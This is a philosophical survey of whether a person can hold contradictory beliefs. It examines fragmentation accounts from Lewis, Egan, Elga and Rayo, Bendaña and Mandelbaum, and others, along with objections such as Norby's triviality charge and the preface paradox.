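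Reclassifying an apparent belief as another kind of mental state is sometimes justified. Alief would be worth distinguishing from belief even if the two never conflicted, because it responds to different things and combines differently with desire. Reclassification becomes a problem when philosophers replace one explanation with another each time a test goes badly. Tarnowski finds this pattern in the literature on delusions, where philosophers have proposed that patients mean something unusual by "dead", that they reason from an unusual framework, or that they only imagine what they claim to believe. He thinks it is more fruitful to accept that the patient believes something absurd and look for the cause.

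The contradiction in Nishio and Mori's patient, who said he was dead, is hard to explain away. He had not changed his mind, had no apparent reason to lie, and understood the word "dead" well enough to see that his claim was illogical. He was even making plans, saying that he would get a death certificate from his doctor and would have to take it to the city office early the following week. He is only one patient, and talking about an errand is weaker evidence of belief than running it, but his conviction played at least part of the role that functionalists expect a belief to play.

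A theorist may still refuse to call an apparent contradiction a contradiction in belief. Johnston considers the proposal that people can only *accept* inconsistent claims, meaning that they use them in reasoning and action without believing them. She is willing to give up the word "belief", but points out that belief would then matter much less to anyone who wants to know how people think. The change would also do little to help a functionalist, who would face the same difficulty with anyone who accepted both p and not-p, because the accepted claims would still guide inference and action.

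## How does splitting a believer into consistent parts work?

If some people hold contradictory beliefs, a functionalist can still keep the causal role of belief by denying that the two beliefs ever guide the same action or inference. Functionalists usually do this by dividing the believer's beliefs into fragments, each of which is consistent and guides only some of what she does. Philosophers often call this approach fragmentation. The division is called a partition, although the fragments may share beliefs.

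Lewis explained his own inconsistent beliefs about Princeton this way. The belief that Nassau Street ran east-west belonged to one fragment, the belief that the railway ran north-south belonged to another, and the belief that they were parallel belonged to both. Different fragments were active in different situations.

In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan imagines how Lewis would have behaved. When asked on Nassau Street to point north, he points at right angles to the street, but when asked on the train, he points along the tracks. In both places he thinks the street and the tracks are parallel, and he gets from one to the other by walking at right angles to both.

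A believer's situation and task select a fragment, which combines with his desires to produce an action. The belief that would have produced the opposite action is in a fragment that is not in use, so it does not interfere. If Lewis wants to walk north, he follows the railway when he starts beside it and walks away from Nassau Street when he starts there.

Frank Ramsey described belief as a map by which we steer. Egan borrows an amendment from the philosopher Seth Yalcin, who compares a person's beliefs to an atlas from which she selects a map. Egan thinks a single map containing contradictions would misdescribe people like Lewis, who behaved as if he had one sensible picture of Princeton in some situations and a different sensible picture in others. He did not choose his directions at random or read up on exotic geometries to get around town.

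### The formal model

The model needs one addition to the sets of possible worlds used so far. Let a context c be a situation together with a task, such as being on the train and looking for north. A function f assigns to each context a set of worlds f(c), which is never empty. Three rules connect f to belief and action:

1. In context c, the agent acts in a way that would satisfy her desires if the actual world were in f(c).
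2. She believes q in context c if q is true in every world in f(c), that is, if f(c) ⊆ [q].
3. She believes q, without qualification, if she believes it in at least one context.

Now let e be the proposition that the street runs roughly east-west, n that the railway runs roughly north-south, and r that the two are roughly parallel. Lewis's fragments are then

f(street) = [e] ∩ [r]
f(train) = [n] ∩ [r]

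Neither set is empty, since each pair of beliefs could be true together. But no world belongs to [e], [n] and [r] at once, so every world in f(street) is one where n is false:

f(street) ⊆ W − [n]
f(train) ⊆ [n]

By rule 3, Lewis believes that the railway runs north-south and also believes that it does not. In this model he has these contradictory beliefs even if he never drew the inference, because his beliefs in each context are represented by a set of worlds, and he therefore believes everything that follows from them. Lewis was inclined to accept this idealization for single fragments, but admitted that it would take some strenuous defending. He does not believe the conjunction "n and not-n", because it is true in no world and he could believe it only if f(c) were empty.

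Rule 3 could instead require that q be true in *every* fragment. Lewis would then still have believed that the street and the railway were parallel, but not that the street ran east-west, even while he relied on this to find north. He allows that this stricter notion is legitimate. Its drawback is that a person may fail to believe something that is explicitly among her beliefs.

An account of a fragmented believer must list the fragments and say in which contexts each is in use. Egan points out that a list alone would not distinguish Lewis from a man who navigates by the east-west map on the train and the north-south map on the street. The contexts must include tasks as well as situations, because one person can use two fragments at once. Egan's example, adapted from Robert Stalnaker, is Ron, a shrewd chess player who is hopeless at explaining strategy. Ron sometimes plays an expert game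 while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice. He is in one situation, but one set of beliefs guides his moves and another guides his advice.

Lewis could not correct his mistake just by pooling his beliefs, because in the model the sets f(street) and f(train) have no world in common. When he finally thought about the whole layout, he kept r and gave up both e and n.

The same approach works with degrees of belief, which Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, prefer to all-or-nothing belief. Each context c has its own probability function Pr_c, and the rational action in c is the one with the highest expected utility:

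EU_c(a) = Σ_w Pr_c(w) × U(a, w)

Here U(a, w) measures how well action a would turn out for the agent in world w. She weighs each outcome by how likely she thinks it is in that context. Suppose that on the train Lewis is 90 per cent confident that the railway runs north-south, but on Nassau Street he is only 5 per cent confident of it. His degrees of belief obey the laws of probability within each context, but if belief requires two-thirds confidence, he believes n on the train and not-n on Nassau Street.

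### Fragments as patterns of guidance

Philosophers disagree about what puts two beliefs in different fragments. Lewis, Stalnaker and Egan hold that it is a pattern in what guides the person's behaviour. Lewis says only that something about how the beliefs are stored or used keeps them from all appearing at once.

The pattern is common even where there is no contradiction. A friend of Egan's was watching a film at home when a storm cut off the electricity. The friend decided to check email instead, went upstairs and tried to switch on the computer. When nothing happened, the friend was embarrassed rather than surprised. The friend clearly knew that computers need electricity, but that belief did not guide the decision to go upstairs.

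Elga and Rayo make the pattern more precise with what they call an access table. Each row lists a condition in which the agent has to make a choice and the information available to her in that condition. Their comparison is with telephone directories. A directory sorted by name contains the same information as one sorted by number, but only the second quickly tells a caller whose number he has. Human memory can be just as one-sided. Jack has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he groans and can't remember. His table therefore contains the following rows:

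| Condition | Information available to Jack |
|---|---|
| Someone gives him a name and asks for the apartment | The person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden |
| Someone gives him an apartment and asks for the name | None that helps |

Saying simply that Jack believes, or doesn't believe, that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H can't explain why he can answer only one of the two questions. If he believed it, he should be able to answer both, and if he didn't, he should be able to answer neither. Elga and Rayo conclude that a description of his mind must specify what information is available for which purpose. Access tables also allow for contradictory beliefs, since one row can contain p and another not-p.

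An access table does not specify how a mind stores its information. Two rows need not correspond to two parts of the brain, and the information in a row need not be stored in advance, as long as the agent can produce it quickly when she needs it. Elga and Rayo imagine a cantina full of aliens whose minds work in radically different ways but who may still have access to the same information for the same purpose. This neutrality suits functionalists, who hold that it does not matter what realizes a belief. But it also means the table describes the division without explaining what keeps the fragments apart. A table with narrow enough conditions could fit any behaviour, so Elga and Rayo want conditions broad enough to give a reasonably systematic description of what the agent does.

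### Davidson's causal boundary

Davidson divides the mind for a different reason. One belief often causes another by being a reason for it, as when the belief that Ann has gone out leads someone to believe that nobody will answer her door. But a mental state can also cause another without being a reason for it. This is common between people. When a shopkeeper who wants to sell umbrellas convinces a customer that it is going to rain, his wish to make a sale causes her belief, but it is no reason to think that it will rain. Davidson holds that the same can happen within one person, and that when it does, there is a boundary between two parts of the person's mind.

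Carlos, the learner driver who expects to fail his test, is an example. In Johnston's retelling, the thought of failing is especially painful when Carlos is trying to practise. This pain causes him to believe that he will pass, but it is no evidence that he will. His belief that he will fail causes the pain, so it helps cause the belief that contradicts it. If the two beliefs were in the same part of his mind, his belief that he will fail would be a reason to reject the belief that he will pass. Davidson puts them in different parts to explain how Carlos can have both.

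This explains why Carlos came to have the second belief and why he keeps it, which an access table does not. But it does not determine which belief guides which action. Carlos might book extra lessons because he expects to fail, and on the same afternoon plan a driving holiday because he expects to pass. A functionalist would still need something like the function f to connect each part of his mind to the actions it guides.

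Davidson's explanation also does not extend easily to Lewis. Nothing suggests that Lewis wanted the railway to run north-south, or that his belief about the street caused his belief about the railway. He had not put the two beliefs together. Contradictory beliefs can come from wishful thinking or from failing to make a connection, and a theory of fragments that covers only one of these is incomplete.

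### Separate stores in memory

According to Bendaña and Mandelbaum, in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, the mind is divided because it stores beliefs in separate places. They contrast this with a picture that they call the Web of Belief, after a metaphor of Quine's, on which all of a person's beliefs form a single network. They do not claim that any philosopher accepts every part of the Web, but they think that many models of the mind take it for granted. Their own view, which they call Fragmentation, opposes it point by point:

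| The Web | Fragmentation |
|---|---|
| A person's beliefs are all in one database. | Her beliefs are in separate data structures, each of which the mind can access independently. |
| When she revises a belief, her whole set of beliefs affects the outcome. | She normally revises one fragment at a time. |
| When one belief changes, the rest adjust to stay consistent with it. | A contradiction within a fragment sets off a revision, but a contradiction between fragments need not. |
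| Her mind stores each belief only once. | Different fragments may contain copies of the same belief. |
| A belief is harder to give up if this would require more changes elsewhere. | A belief is harder to give up if there are more copies of it. |

If the Web is correct, learning something new should normally remove any beliefs that are inconsistent with it, and a change of surroundings should not affect what people remember or infer unless it is relevant to the task. If Fragmentation is correct, people should store a lot of inconsistent information, and even an irrelevant change of surroundings can greatly affect what they remember or infer.

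The remaining prediction is about which beliefs are hardest to give up. Rejecting a law of logic or arithmetic would require endless changes to other beliefs, so if beliefs form a Web, these laws should be the most secure. Bendaña and Mandelbaum expect people to cling harder to flattering beliefs about themselves, because these beliefs have copies in so many fragments. They ask the reader to imagine hearing first that mathematicians have invented an algebra in which 2 + 2 need not equal 4, and then that leading ethicists have been watching her closely and have concluded that she is a very bad person. Most people would find the news about algebra easier to accept.

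Experiments on conditioning illustrate the prediction about surroundings. A dog learns in one place that a bell means food. In another place, the experimenter rings the bell without food until the dog stops salivating. When the dog returns to the first place, the bell makes it salivate again. Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose that the dog has more than one copy of the association, and that the second round of training changed only the copy active at the time. Similar effects occur in humans. But a learned association need not be a belief, so these experiments are better evidence that memory depends on context than that anyone has contradictory beliefs.

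They also propose a mechanism for selecting fragments. Each fragment has a heading, usually a concept of the place where the person acquired the information in it. Someone who visits a café called Bar Bert for the first time opens a new fragment under that heading, and if she learns the word "pusillanimous" there, it goes into the Bar Bert fragment. Later, she will remember the word more quickly if something reminds her of the café. When she needs some information, her mind first searches the fragment that is already active, then looks for a heading that matches what she is thinking about. If this fails, it looks for headings that match other things she has noticed around her, and finally searches the largest fragment. The search stops as soon as it succeeds, so two fragments with contradictory beliefs are unlikely to be active together.

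A memory study by Almut Hupbach and colleagues fits this proposal. People memorized twenty everyday objects and later learned a second list. Some went back to the original room for the second list and were reminded of the first. When these people later tried to recall the first list, they included many objects from the second, but they did not include objects from the first list when recalling the second. People who learned the second list in a different room mixed up the lists much less. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that the reminder had reopened the fragment for the first list, so the new objects went into it.

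When two fragments with contradictory beliefs become active together, Bendaña and Mandelbaum expect them to merge. The mind would combine the fragments' contents and either delete the weaker belief or move it to another fragment. They call this principle speculative, and suspect that the truth about memory lies somewhere between the Web and Fragmentation.

Their view is closer to Elga and Rayo's than talk of separate storage suggests. They see no important difference between two databases, only one of which the mind can access at a time, and one database, only half of which it can access. They admit they have no idea how to tell whether a failure to find information comes from poor organization or from a poor search. Their theory goes beyond an access table by explaining how fragments open, get copied and merge, and experiments can test this explanation.

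### Answers to the three difficulties

The first difficulty for a causal-functional theory was that, if the definition of belief forbids contradictory beliefs, someone who has them has no beliefs at all. Partition allows the theory to limit the ban to a single fragment:

(a′) If someone believes p in a fragment, she does not believe not-p in that fragment.

The Ramsey sentence must then describe a relation between a person, a proposition and a fragment, not just a person and a proposition. Lewis satisfies this version of the theory, so he still counts as having a mind and all his ordinary beliefs. Egan warns functionalists not to define belief in a way that assumes a single, unified set of beliefs, because real people would then not count as believers. (a′) avoids this mistake because it doesn't rule out conflicts between fragments.

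Davidson can accept (a′) too, since he wants each part of a mind to be largely rational. On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory, a fragment can briefly contain both p and not-p, which causes discomfort and leads the person to revise one of the beliefs or move it to another fragment. Consistency is then a typical effect of how beliefs interact, so the definition of belief does not have to guarantee it. This fits well with the idea that a belief is whatever has certain typical causes and effects.

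Splitting a believer into parts could also explain how two beliefs can have opposite effects on action without one always interfering with the other. On the models of Lewis, Egan, and Elga and Rayo, a belief's "typical" effects are those it has in contexts where its fragment is in use. This is a good answer as long as something keeps the beliefs apart. Bendaña and Mandelbaum attribute the separation to the way the mind searches its memory. Davidson's boundary explains why Carlos's pessimism does not destroy his optimism, but not why he would act on one rather than the other if both are active while he decides whether to book a holiday.

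The last difficulty was that no action could succeed if success required all of a contradictory believer's beliefs to be true. With fragments, each context has its own success condition:

S(c) = f(c)

When Lewis looks for north on the train, his action succeeds in the worlds where the railway runs north-south and is parallel to the street. There are many such worlds, even if ours is not one of them. The woman with contradictory beliefs about a railway and the man with contradictory beliefs about the age of the universe also no longer share the same total state of belief, since their fragments contain different worlds.

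This also helps with individual beliefs, because it gives a principled reason to leave out not-p when working out what the belief that p contributes to an action. The belief that not-p played no part in producing the action. For example, Carlos's plans for a driving holiday depend on his passing the test, and his belief that he will fail has nothing to do with whether they would work. Bendaña and Mandelbaum can use the same method, but they need it less because they assume that stored beliefs have contents and do not try to derive those contents from successful action.

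### Can a divided mind be better than a unified one?

Egan (2008), in *Seeing and believing*, argues that someone whose ways of forming beliefs are unreliable may be better off with a mind divided into fragments, even if she has a large memory and plenty of time to think.

Suppose that seeing something automatically makes a person believe it, so when she looks at a straight stick half under water, she comes to believe that it is bent. If her mind is fully unified, this belief immediately affects all her other beliefs and guides everything she does. If her mind is divided, the mistake may affect only a few of her actions, while another fragment still contains the belief that the stick is straight.

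Egan's later paper gives a more general comparison between two people whose evidence strongly supports p. One believes not-p in every context, while the other believes p in some contexts and suspends judgement in the rest. The second person is responding better to the evidence, although her mind is less unified. A third person who believed p in every context would do better still, but Egan argues that an imperfect believer may not have that option.

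Egan also mentions beliefs that a person cannot comfortably live by. A student might become convinced in a philosophy seminar that nothing causes anything, and then play billiards as if the cue ball will move the others. It may be rational for her to keep both beliefs, provided that the sceptical one guides her only in the seminar. This case is less convincing, since she could decide that the seminar's arguments must contain a mistake.

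Some ways of dividing a mind are worse than others. A driver in Baltimore does not need her beliefs about the streets of New Brunswick, and she may even drive better if they don't come to mind. But it would be disastrous if she could remember each city's streets only while driving in the other. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, put more weight on unity than Egan does. On their theory, rational people often have to think in ways that bring their fragments closer together, although they need not work out everything that follows from their beliefs. This is compatible with Egan's argument, since it can be worth connecting one's reliable beliefs while keeping the unreliable ones separate.

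### The preface paradox

Philosophers have also used fragments to defend people against the charge of inconsistency. The logician David Makinson described the preface paradox in 1965. Suppose Anna, a careful author, has written a history book and has good reason to believe each of its claims, p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. She also knows that people make mistakes, so she writes in the preface that at least one claim in the book is false. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet each seems rational. Many philosophers conclude that a set of beliefs can be inconsistent even when each belief in it is rational.

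Ethan Lai's *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox* rejects this conclusion with an argument meant to hold whether or not Anna's mind is unified. If her mind is not unified, Lai argues, the principle that a person's beliefs should all be consistent does not apply to her. That principle applies only when a single system of beliefs guides everything a person does, so we have no reason to call her inconsistent. If her mind is unified, all her claims and the reasons for them are available to her at once, and she has no good reason to believe that one of them is false. Someone who wrote a two-sentence book and remembered why they believed each sentence would have no good reason to add such a preface. Anna's belief in the preface is then unjustified, so her *rational* beliefs are still consistent.

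Neither half of this argument is fully convincing. If a rule does not apply to Anna, it does not follow that she satisfies it. Her beliefs are inconsistent in the ordinary sense that they cannot all be true, whatever fragments they belong to. Partition can keep each fragment consistent. For example, one fragment might contain p₁ and the preface claim, another p₂ and the preface claim, and so on. Each of these pairs could be true as long as the book makes at least two claims. But if a single fragment contained all of the book's claims, Anna would believe in that fragment that the book has no errors, and in another that it has at least one. Partition would then give her contradictory beliefs, so it would not defend her against the charge of inconsistency.

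The case where Anna's mind is unified has a simpler solution. Suppose her book makes 300 claims, that she is 99 per cent confident in each, and that an error in one would not make an error in another any more or less likely. Her confidence that they are all true should then be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

She should therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the book contains a mistake, even if she remembers every claim and all the evidence for it. Lai considers the reply that Anna may have missed evidence against one of her claims, and answers that taking such possibilities seriously would lead to scepticism about everything. But allowing a one per cent chance of error in a historical claim is ordinary caution rather than scepticism.

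This makes the preface paradox a weaker argument for fragments than Lewis's confusion about Princeton. A single set of degrees of belief can explain why Anna stands by each of her claims and still expects to find a mistake, but no single set can explain how Lewis would point north. He would confidently point along the railway when he was on the train and at right angles to a certain street when he was in town, even though he thought the street and the railway were parallel.

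## What decides where one part of a believer ends and another begins?

Dividing a believer into fragments lets a functionalist hold that a belief has its typical effects whenever its fragment is in use. This helps only if we can tell when a fragment is in use. If the only sign that Lewis is using his east-west fragment is that he acts as though Nassau Street runs east-west, mentioning the fragment adds nothing to a description of what he did.

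### Norby's argument

Norby (2014), in *Against fragmentation*, argues that fragments are just this sort of redescription. His example is a man called Magellan, who believes that Apple Street runs north-south, that Banana Street runs east-west, and that the two are parallel. Some of the directions he gives would be right if the streets ran as he believes, and others would be right if they were parallel. He has never had all three beliefs in mind at once. A defender of fragments would put the belief that the streets are parallel in one fragment and the other two beliefs in another. Norby's case against this explanation can be set out in eight steps:

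1. Fragments help to explain Magellan's behaviour only if they are real divisions in his mind or belong to a general law that connects belief with behaviour.
2. They probably do not match any division that psychologists recognize, because beliefs on the same side of such a division can guide behaviour at different times.
3. The obvious law is that someone who believes p is disposed to reason and act as if p is true whenever the fragment containing that belief is active.
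4. But for a fragment to be active is just for the beliefs in it to guide what the person does.
5. So the law states only that people are disposed to act as if p when they are disposed to act as if p.
6. Replacing "active" with conditions that psychologists have discovered would make the law informative, but it would then have no need to mention fragments.
7. A weaker law, that someone who believes p will act as if p in *some* circumstances, is also true of states that are not beliefs.
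8. Therefore, fragments do not help to explain Magellan's behaviour.

Research on memory supports step 2. People remember something more easily if they have recalled it recently or often, or if something reminds them of it. Someone who cannot name the capital of Oregon may remember it when given the letters "Sal". Such cues can affect one memory without affecting others in the same system. Psychologists widely accept, for example, that knowledge about animals and about tools depends on separate systems. Suppose a woman believes that octopuses have eight legs, that they are not arachnids, and that every creature with eight legs is an arachnid. A picture of an octopus may remind her of octopuses but not spiders, so she never notices the conflict. A boundary between fragments would then have to run through her animal system.

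For step 7, Norby uses an attitude that Stalnaker calls acceptance. Someone complains that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. His listener knows that the tooth is not gold, but she does not correct him because she wants to keep the conversation going. She acts in some circumstances as if the tooth is gold, yet she does not believe it. On the older view, believers act as if p across a wide range of circumstances, so it is easy to exclude her. Norby admits that this view does not address Magellan's case.

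### What fragments can predict

Step 2 is the easiest to resist, since fragments need not match the systems that psychologists have already named. On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory, fragments depend mainly on where a person learned something. If the woman learned about octopuses at an aquarium and about spiders at school, the theory predicts a boundary inside her animal system. Norby's point about cues raises a more serious worry. Almost every memory has some cues of its own, so if different cues were enough to separate two fragments, people would have nearly as many fragments as beliefs.

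Norby is right that the law in step 3 is trivial if "active" means what he says it does. But a theory of fragments also implies that certain beliefs guide behaviour *together*. Suppose p and q are in the same fragment and q is in no other. Then if q is guiding someone's behaviour now, p should be available to guide it too. This implication is not trivial, because it could be false. If Lewis points north along the railway, we can predict that he will sit on a particular side of the carriage to avoid the evening sun. If his pointing and his choice of seat varied independently, that would be evidence against the fragment.

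The same point answers step 6. If psychologists discovered that each belief has its own conditions of recall, fragments would be superfluous. But they might instead discover that beliefs acquired together tend to be recalled together, and a law about such groups would be a law about fragments, even if it didn't use that word. The study in which a reminder of one list of objects led people to mix in objects from a second list is some evidence for groups, although remembering a list is very different from having beliefs about the world.

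One might borrow the notion of activation from psychologists. They can study activation independently of what a person goes on to do, so the law would no longer be trivial. Norby replies that the law would then be false, because activated knowledge often has no effect on behaviour. A functionalist can accept that it often has no effect, since causal roles concern only what *typically* happens.

Elga and Rayo rely on broad conditions to keep their access tables from being trivial. They leave open whether one table is objectively correct or whether a table is just a model, judged by its usefulness. If it is only a model, Norby's doubts about whether fragments are real matter less. But a functionalist needs more than a useful model, because if the belief that p is whatever state occupies a certain causal role, something in the person must occupy that role, and something must determine when it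 has its effects.

The listener who accepts that the tooth is gold is less of a problem for functionalists than Norby suggests. He allows that one might distinguish belief from acceptance by their causes, but thinks this overlooks a difference in behaviour. But a state's causal role includes both its causes and its effects on behaviour. The listener goes along with the remark because she has decided to, and her belief that the tooth is *not* gold limits how far she does so. If the police asked her to describe the thief, she would correct the mistake. Lewis had no such reservation about the railway while on the train, and would have told the police that it ran north-south.

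### Egan's unsolved questions

Egan takes the danger of triviality seriously. He thinks there should be something a person could do that would make it wrong to explain her behaviour by her beliefs, and he calls the question of which limits on fragments are suitable open and urgent.

It is not his only one. A theory must also explain how fragments respond to new information. Egan imagines Lucille, who says she doesn't know when someone asks for the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*. If the question is whether the child's name was Gretl, she answers, "Yes, of course." Lucille must have learned the name at some point. If everything she learned went into every fragment, she could have answered both questions. Her fragments would also grow more alike with everything she learned, until there was little left to divide them. So a complete description of a fragment has three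 parts:

⟨what it contains, which behaviour it guides, which evidence changes it⟩

This makes the theory more complicated but also easier to test. A theorist who specifies all three for Lucille can predict which questions she will be able to answer after seeing the film again. Without the third, the theorist could explain any result afterwards by claiming that the new information had reached some fragments and not others.

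Egan also asks what people should do when they discover that two fragments conflict. Inferring everything from the contradiction would be very bad. Weighing the evidence and giving up the less supported belief seems pretty good, but there is no general theory of how to do this, and theories of how a unified mind should revise its beliefs offer little guidance.

### Chess, arithmetic and too many fragments

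Wolfgang Schwarz's *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)* (2004) proposes three conditions for saying that someone's beliefs are fragmented: in some contexts, the best explanation of her actions is that she takes p to be true; in others, the best explanation is that she does not; and the difference is not a change of mind. These conditions are hard to meet because a simpler explanation is usually better. If someone claims to be a vegetarian while eating a steak, we should first suspect that he doesn't mean it, or that he has an odd idea of what a vegetarian is. Schwarz allows that some split-brain patients meet the conditions.

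Lewis, as Egan describes him, also meets Schwarz's conditions. To explain his behaviour without fragments, we would have to say that he changed his mind whenever he boarded the train and changed it back when he reached Nassau Street, with no new evidence either time. Changes of mind could not explain Ron's behaviour at all, because he plays chess well and gives bad advice about it at the same time. Schwarz's conditions are therefore better taken as a rule for when to appeal to fragments than as an objection to them.

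Schwarz also objects when Stalnaker and others use fragments more ambitiously, to explain why people fail to see what follows from their beliefs. In the possible-worlds model, a believer believes everything that follows from any single fragment. She can therefore miss a conclusion only if its premises are in different fragments, and she reaches it by combining them. Schwarz finds it incredible that every calculation works this way, because nearly every mathematical belief would then need its own fragment.

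An example from his later essay shows how quickly the fragments would multiply. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, describes explaining to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. If the digits of a two-digit number are a and b, then

10a + b = 9a + (a + b)

Since 9a is always divisible by 3, the whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when a + b is. His daughter already knew everything he told her and only had to put it together. If fragments explained this, she would have needed several for one small piece of arithmetic. Additional fragments would not have helped anyway, because mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so in this model every fragment already contains them. Stalnaker answers that people who do mathematics learn about symbols, but Schwarz doubts that this could explain the reasoning of a Martian who knew nothing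 about symbols.

The chess example does not depend on mathematics in this way. A poor player knows the rules and the position of the pieces, which together imply that one move is better than another, but he chooses the worse move. If fragments explained his mistake, he would have had to ignore either the rules or the position when he decided. But he took both into account. A reader of Schwarz's blog replied that a bad player may know both and still look only three moves ahead. Schwarz answered that this abandons the theory that people miss a consequence only because its premises are in different fragments.

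The best reply is to accept that people also miss consequences for reasons other than fragmentation. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from a rival approach based on how the mind processes representations. In their work on logical omniscience, Elga and Rayo propose that as a person's attention shifts, successive batches of obvious logical information become available to her. A chess player who considers moving his bishop may see what it threatens, then how his opponent could respond, and so on. He knows the rules throughout and misses only the consequences he has not yet reached. Schwarz later judged fragments a promising but still crude idea, since people can often put together two or three facts but not seven or eight.

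This is no objection to using fragments to explain contradictory beliefs, but it does require distinguishing a boundary between fragments from a difficult inference. More time might help the chess player, but reminding him of the rules would not. Lewis, by contrast, needed only to think about the street and the railway together.

### Three signs of a boundary

The literature suggests at least three signs that two beliefs are in different fragments. These signs lead to different predictions about what happens when someone hears that her beliefs contradict each other.

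| Sign of a boundary | Prediction when someone points out the contradiction |
|---|---|
| Different cues bring the two beliefs to mind. | Hearing both stated brings both to mind. She recognizes them as her own and revises one, though it may return in its old surroundings. |
| Information that should change both beliefs changes only one. | She accepts the correction and can repeat it later, but still relies on the old belief for some purposes. |
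| She draws conclusions from each belief but not from the two together. | Once she considers both, she quickly sees what follows. If she doesn't, the inference may simply have been too hard. |

All three fit Lewis fairly well, and he did revise his beliefs once he considered them together. In other cases, some fit and others don't. Bendaña and Mandelbaum discuss a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, in which people read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth message said that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been in the room where the fire started, and the sixth withdrew this. After ten minutes on another task, over 90 per cent of these readers could recall the correction, but 90 per cent still referred to the paint or gas when answering questions about the fire. One reader, asked why the fire had spread so quickly, said that oil fires are hard to put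 out.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that these people had contradictory beliefs, one in a fragment about the causes of the fire and the other in a fragment containing the correction. The failure to update supports this, but the correction came immediately after the original claim, in the same setting, so it is not obvious why it would have created a new fragment. Some of the answers may also have been guesses. One question asked for a *possible* cause of the toxic fumes, and someone who no longer believed the claim about the paint might still mention it because they had no better idea. In a stronger test, readers would have to act on what they believed, for instance by deciding whether firefighters should use water.

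For a causal-functional theory, the failure to draw conclusions from two beliefs together matters most. Fragments are supposed to keep contradictory beliefs from interfering with each other, and beliefs that never contribute to the same inference or decision don't interfere. Different recall cues could explain why people fail to combine two beliefs, and a failure to update could explain why this lasts. Neither is enough alone to separate the beliefs, since people can recall them by different cues and still use both once they have them in mind.

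### People who keep both beliefs

Johnston agrees with Norby that defenders of fragments have not explained when a fragment is active, but thinks the study of memory might fill the gap. She objects instead that people sometimes use contradictory beliefs in the same piece of reasoning. She therefore distinguishes fragments from what she calls belief subsystems. Each subsystem belongs to a mode of reasoning, a set of rules and habits people develop for a common kind of problem. For example, someone deciding whom to trust might rely on the belief that Evan is reliable about cars but not about motorcycles.

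Each subsystem is under some pressure to be consistent, but a person can use two at once. The divisions between beliefs also fall in different places. Johnston thinks navigating by train and navigating on foot are too alike to count as different modes of reasoning, so someone who gets contradictory beliefs from them has made a mistake. Her smoker, by contrast, reached one belief by observing his record and the other by deciding what to do. Johnston thinks that if he were deciding whether to make an expensive bet that he can go a month without a cigarette, he would be irrational to consider only his record or only his power to control what he does.

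The smoker may show none of the three signs of a boundary. He can bring both beliefs to mind, respond to new evidence about either and use both in one decision, so telling him about the contradiction may change nothing. Johnston's distinction explains well where his beliefs came from, but a functionalist who adopts it must explain how both beliefs can influence one decision without cancelling each other out, which is the problem that fragments were supposed to solve.

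In *Can Compartmentalization Make Sense of an Agent Holding Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Lengbeyer (2025) argues that a boundary can separate conflicting beliefs even when the person knows about the conflict. In his view, the mind groups beliefs by the task they serve rather than by topic. The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti had objected that some people are aware of an inconsistency and refuse to correct it. Her main example is a Kahneman and Tversky experiment in which people reversed their preference between two options when the wording changed, and would not alter their answers even after an explanation. Lengbeyer replies that the two wordings can present people with different practical tasks, and that people may be switching rapidly between the two attitudes rather than holding both at once.

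People may well switch in this way, but if they can do so without anyone noticing, a defender of fragments can explain any contradiction by supposing that they did. Norby's charge of triviality then returns. To answer it, Lengbeyer would need some sign of the switch other than the contradictory answers. (The experiment is also about preferences, and a person can reverse a preference without having contradictory beliefs.)

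### Who holds the beliefs?

Nobody would have contradictory beliefs if only the fragments of a divided believer had beliefs, because each fragment is consistent. "Lewis" would be a name for a group of fragments, and Lewis's confusion would be a disagreement between two believers with the same body. Lengbeyer comes close to this view when he compares a divided agent to a loosely integrated collection of agents.

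A functionalist has a good reason to treat the person as the believer. Beliefs cause actions only together with desires, and Lewis's fragments did not each have their own desires. Lewis could leave Nassau Street wanting to catch a train and still want to catch it at the station. Egan's terminology suits this view because it describes states of one person. He calls a single fragment a "belief state" and the whole collection, together with the rules for when each fragment is in use, a "doxastic state". But Egan wonders how divided someone can be and still be one person. If one set of beliefs, memories and plans controlled a body by day and an unrelated set controlled it by night, it would be natural to count two agents.

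Treating the person as the believer does not settle what she believes. Elga and Rayo avoid a simple yes or no, as in the case of Jack and his neighbour, but Bendaña and Mandelbaum are more willing to give one. They discuss a Swedish survey in which researchers secretly reversed some of the moral statements people had judged, so that a person who had called something permissible appeared to have called it forbidden. Some people did not notice and defended the reversed statement. Bendaña and Mandelbaum hold that these people have both attitudes. But Schwarz's third condition applies here, since the respondents may have changed their minds while inventing a defence. To rule this out, one would have to show that the original attitude still guided some of their choices.

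Norby's older view, on which a believer acts as if p across a wide range of circumstances, suggests a stricter standard. Let g(p) be the share of relevant occasions on which the fragment in use contains p. If one consistent fragment guides the person on each occasion, then

g(p) + g(not-p) ≤ 1

If a person believes p only when p guides her on more than half of the relevant occasions, she cannot believe both p and not-p. Suppose Lewis is on the train for 30 per cent of the occasions when he looks for north and on Nassau Street for the other 70 per cent. By this standard, he believes only that the railway does not run north-south. If he starts taking the train often enough, he will come to believe that it does run north-south, without learning anything new about it. Egan also points out that it is not obvious how to measure the range of behaviour that a fragment guides.

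It makes more sense to ask what a state does when it is in use than how often it is used. On the train, Lewis's belief that the railway ran north-south rested on what he took to be evidence, and could combine with whatever he wanted at the time, such as finding north, choosing a shady seat or directing a stranger. That is enough for him to have believed it, even if he rarely took the train. The listener in Norby's example also acts in a limited context as if something is true, but she does so only to avoid interrupting, and would stop as soon as the truth mattered.

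## Can one undivided mind hold contradictory beliefs?

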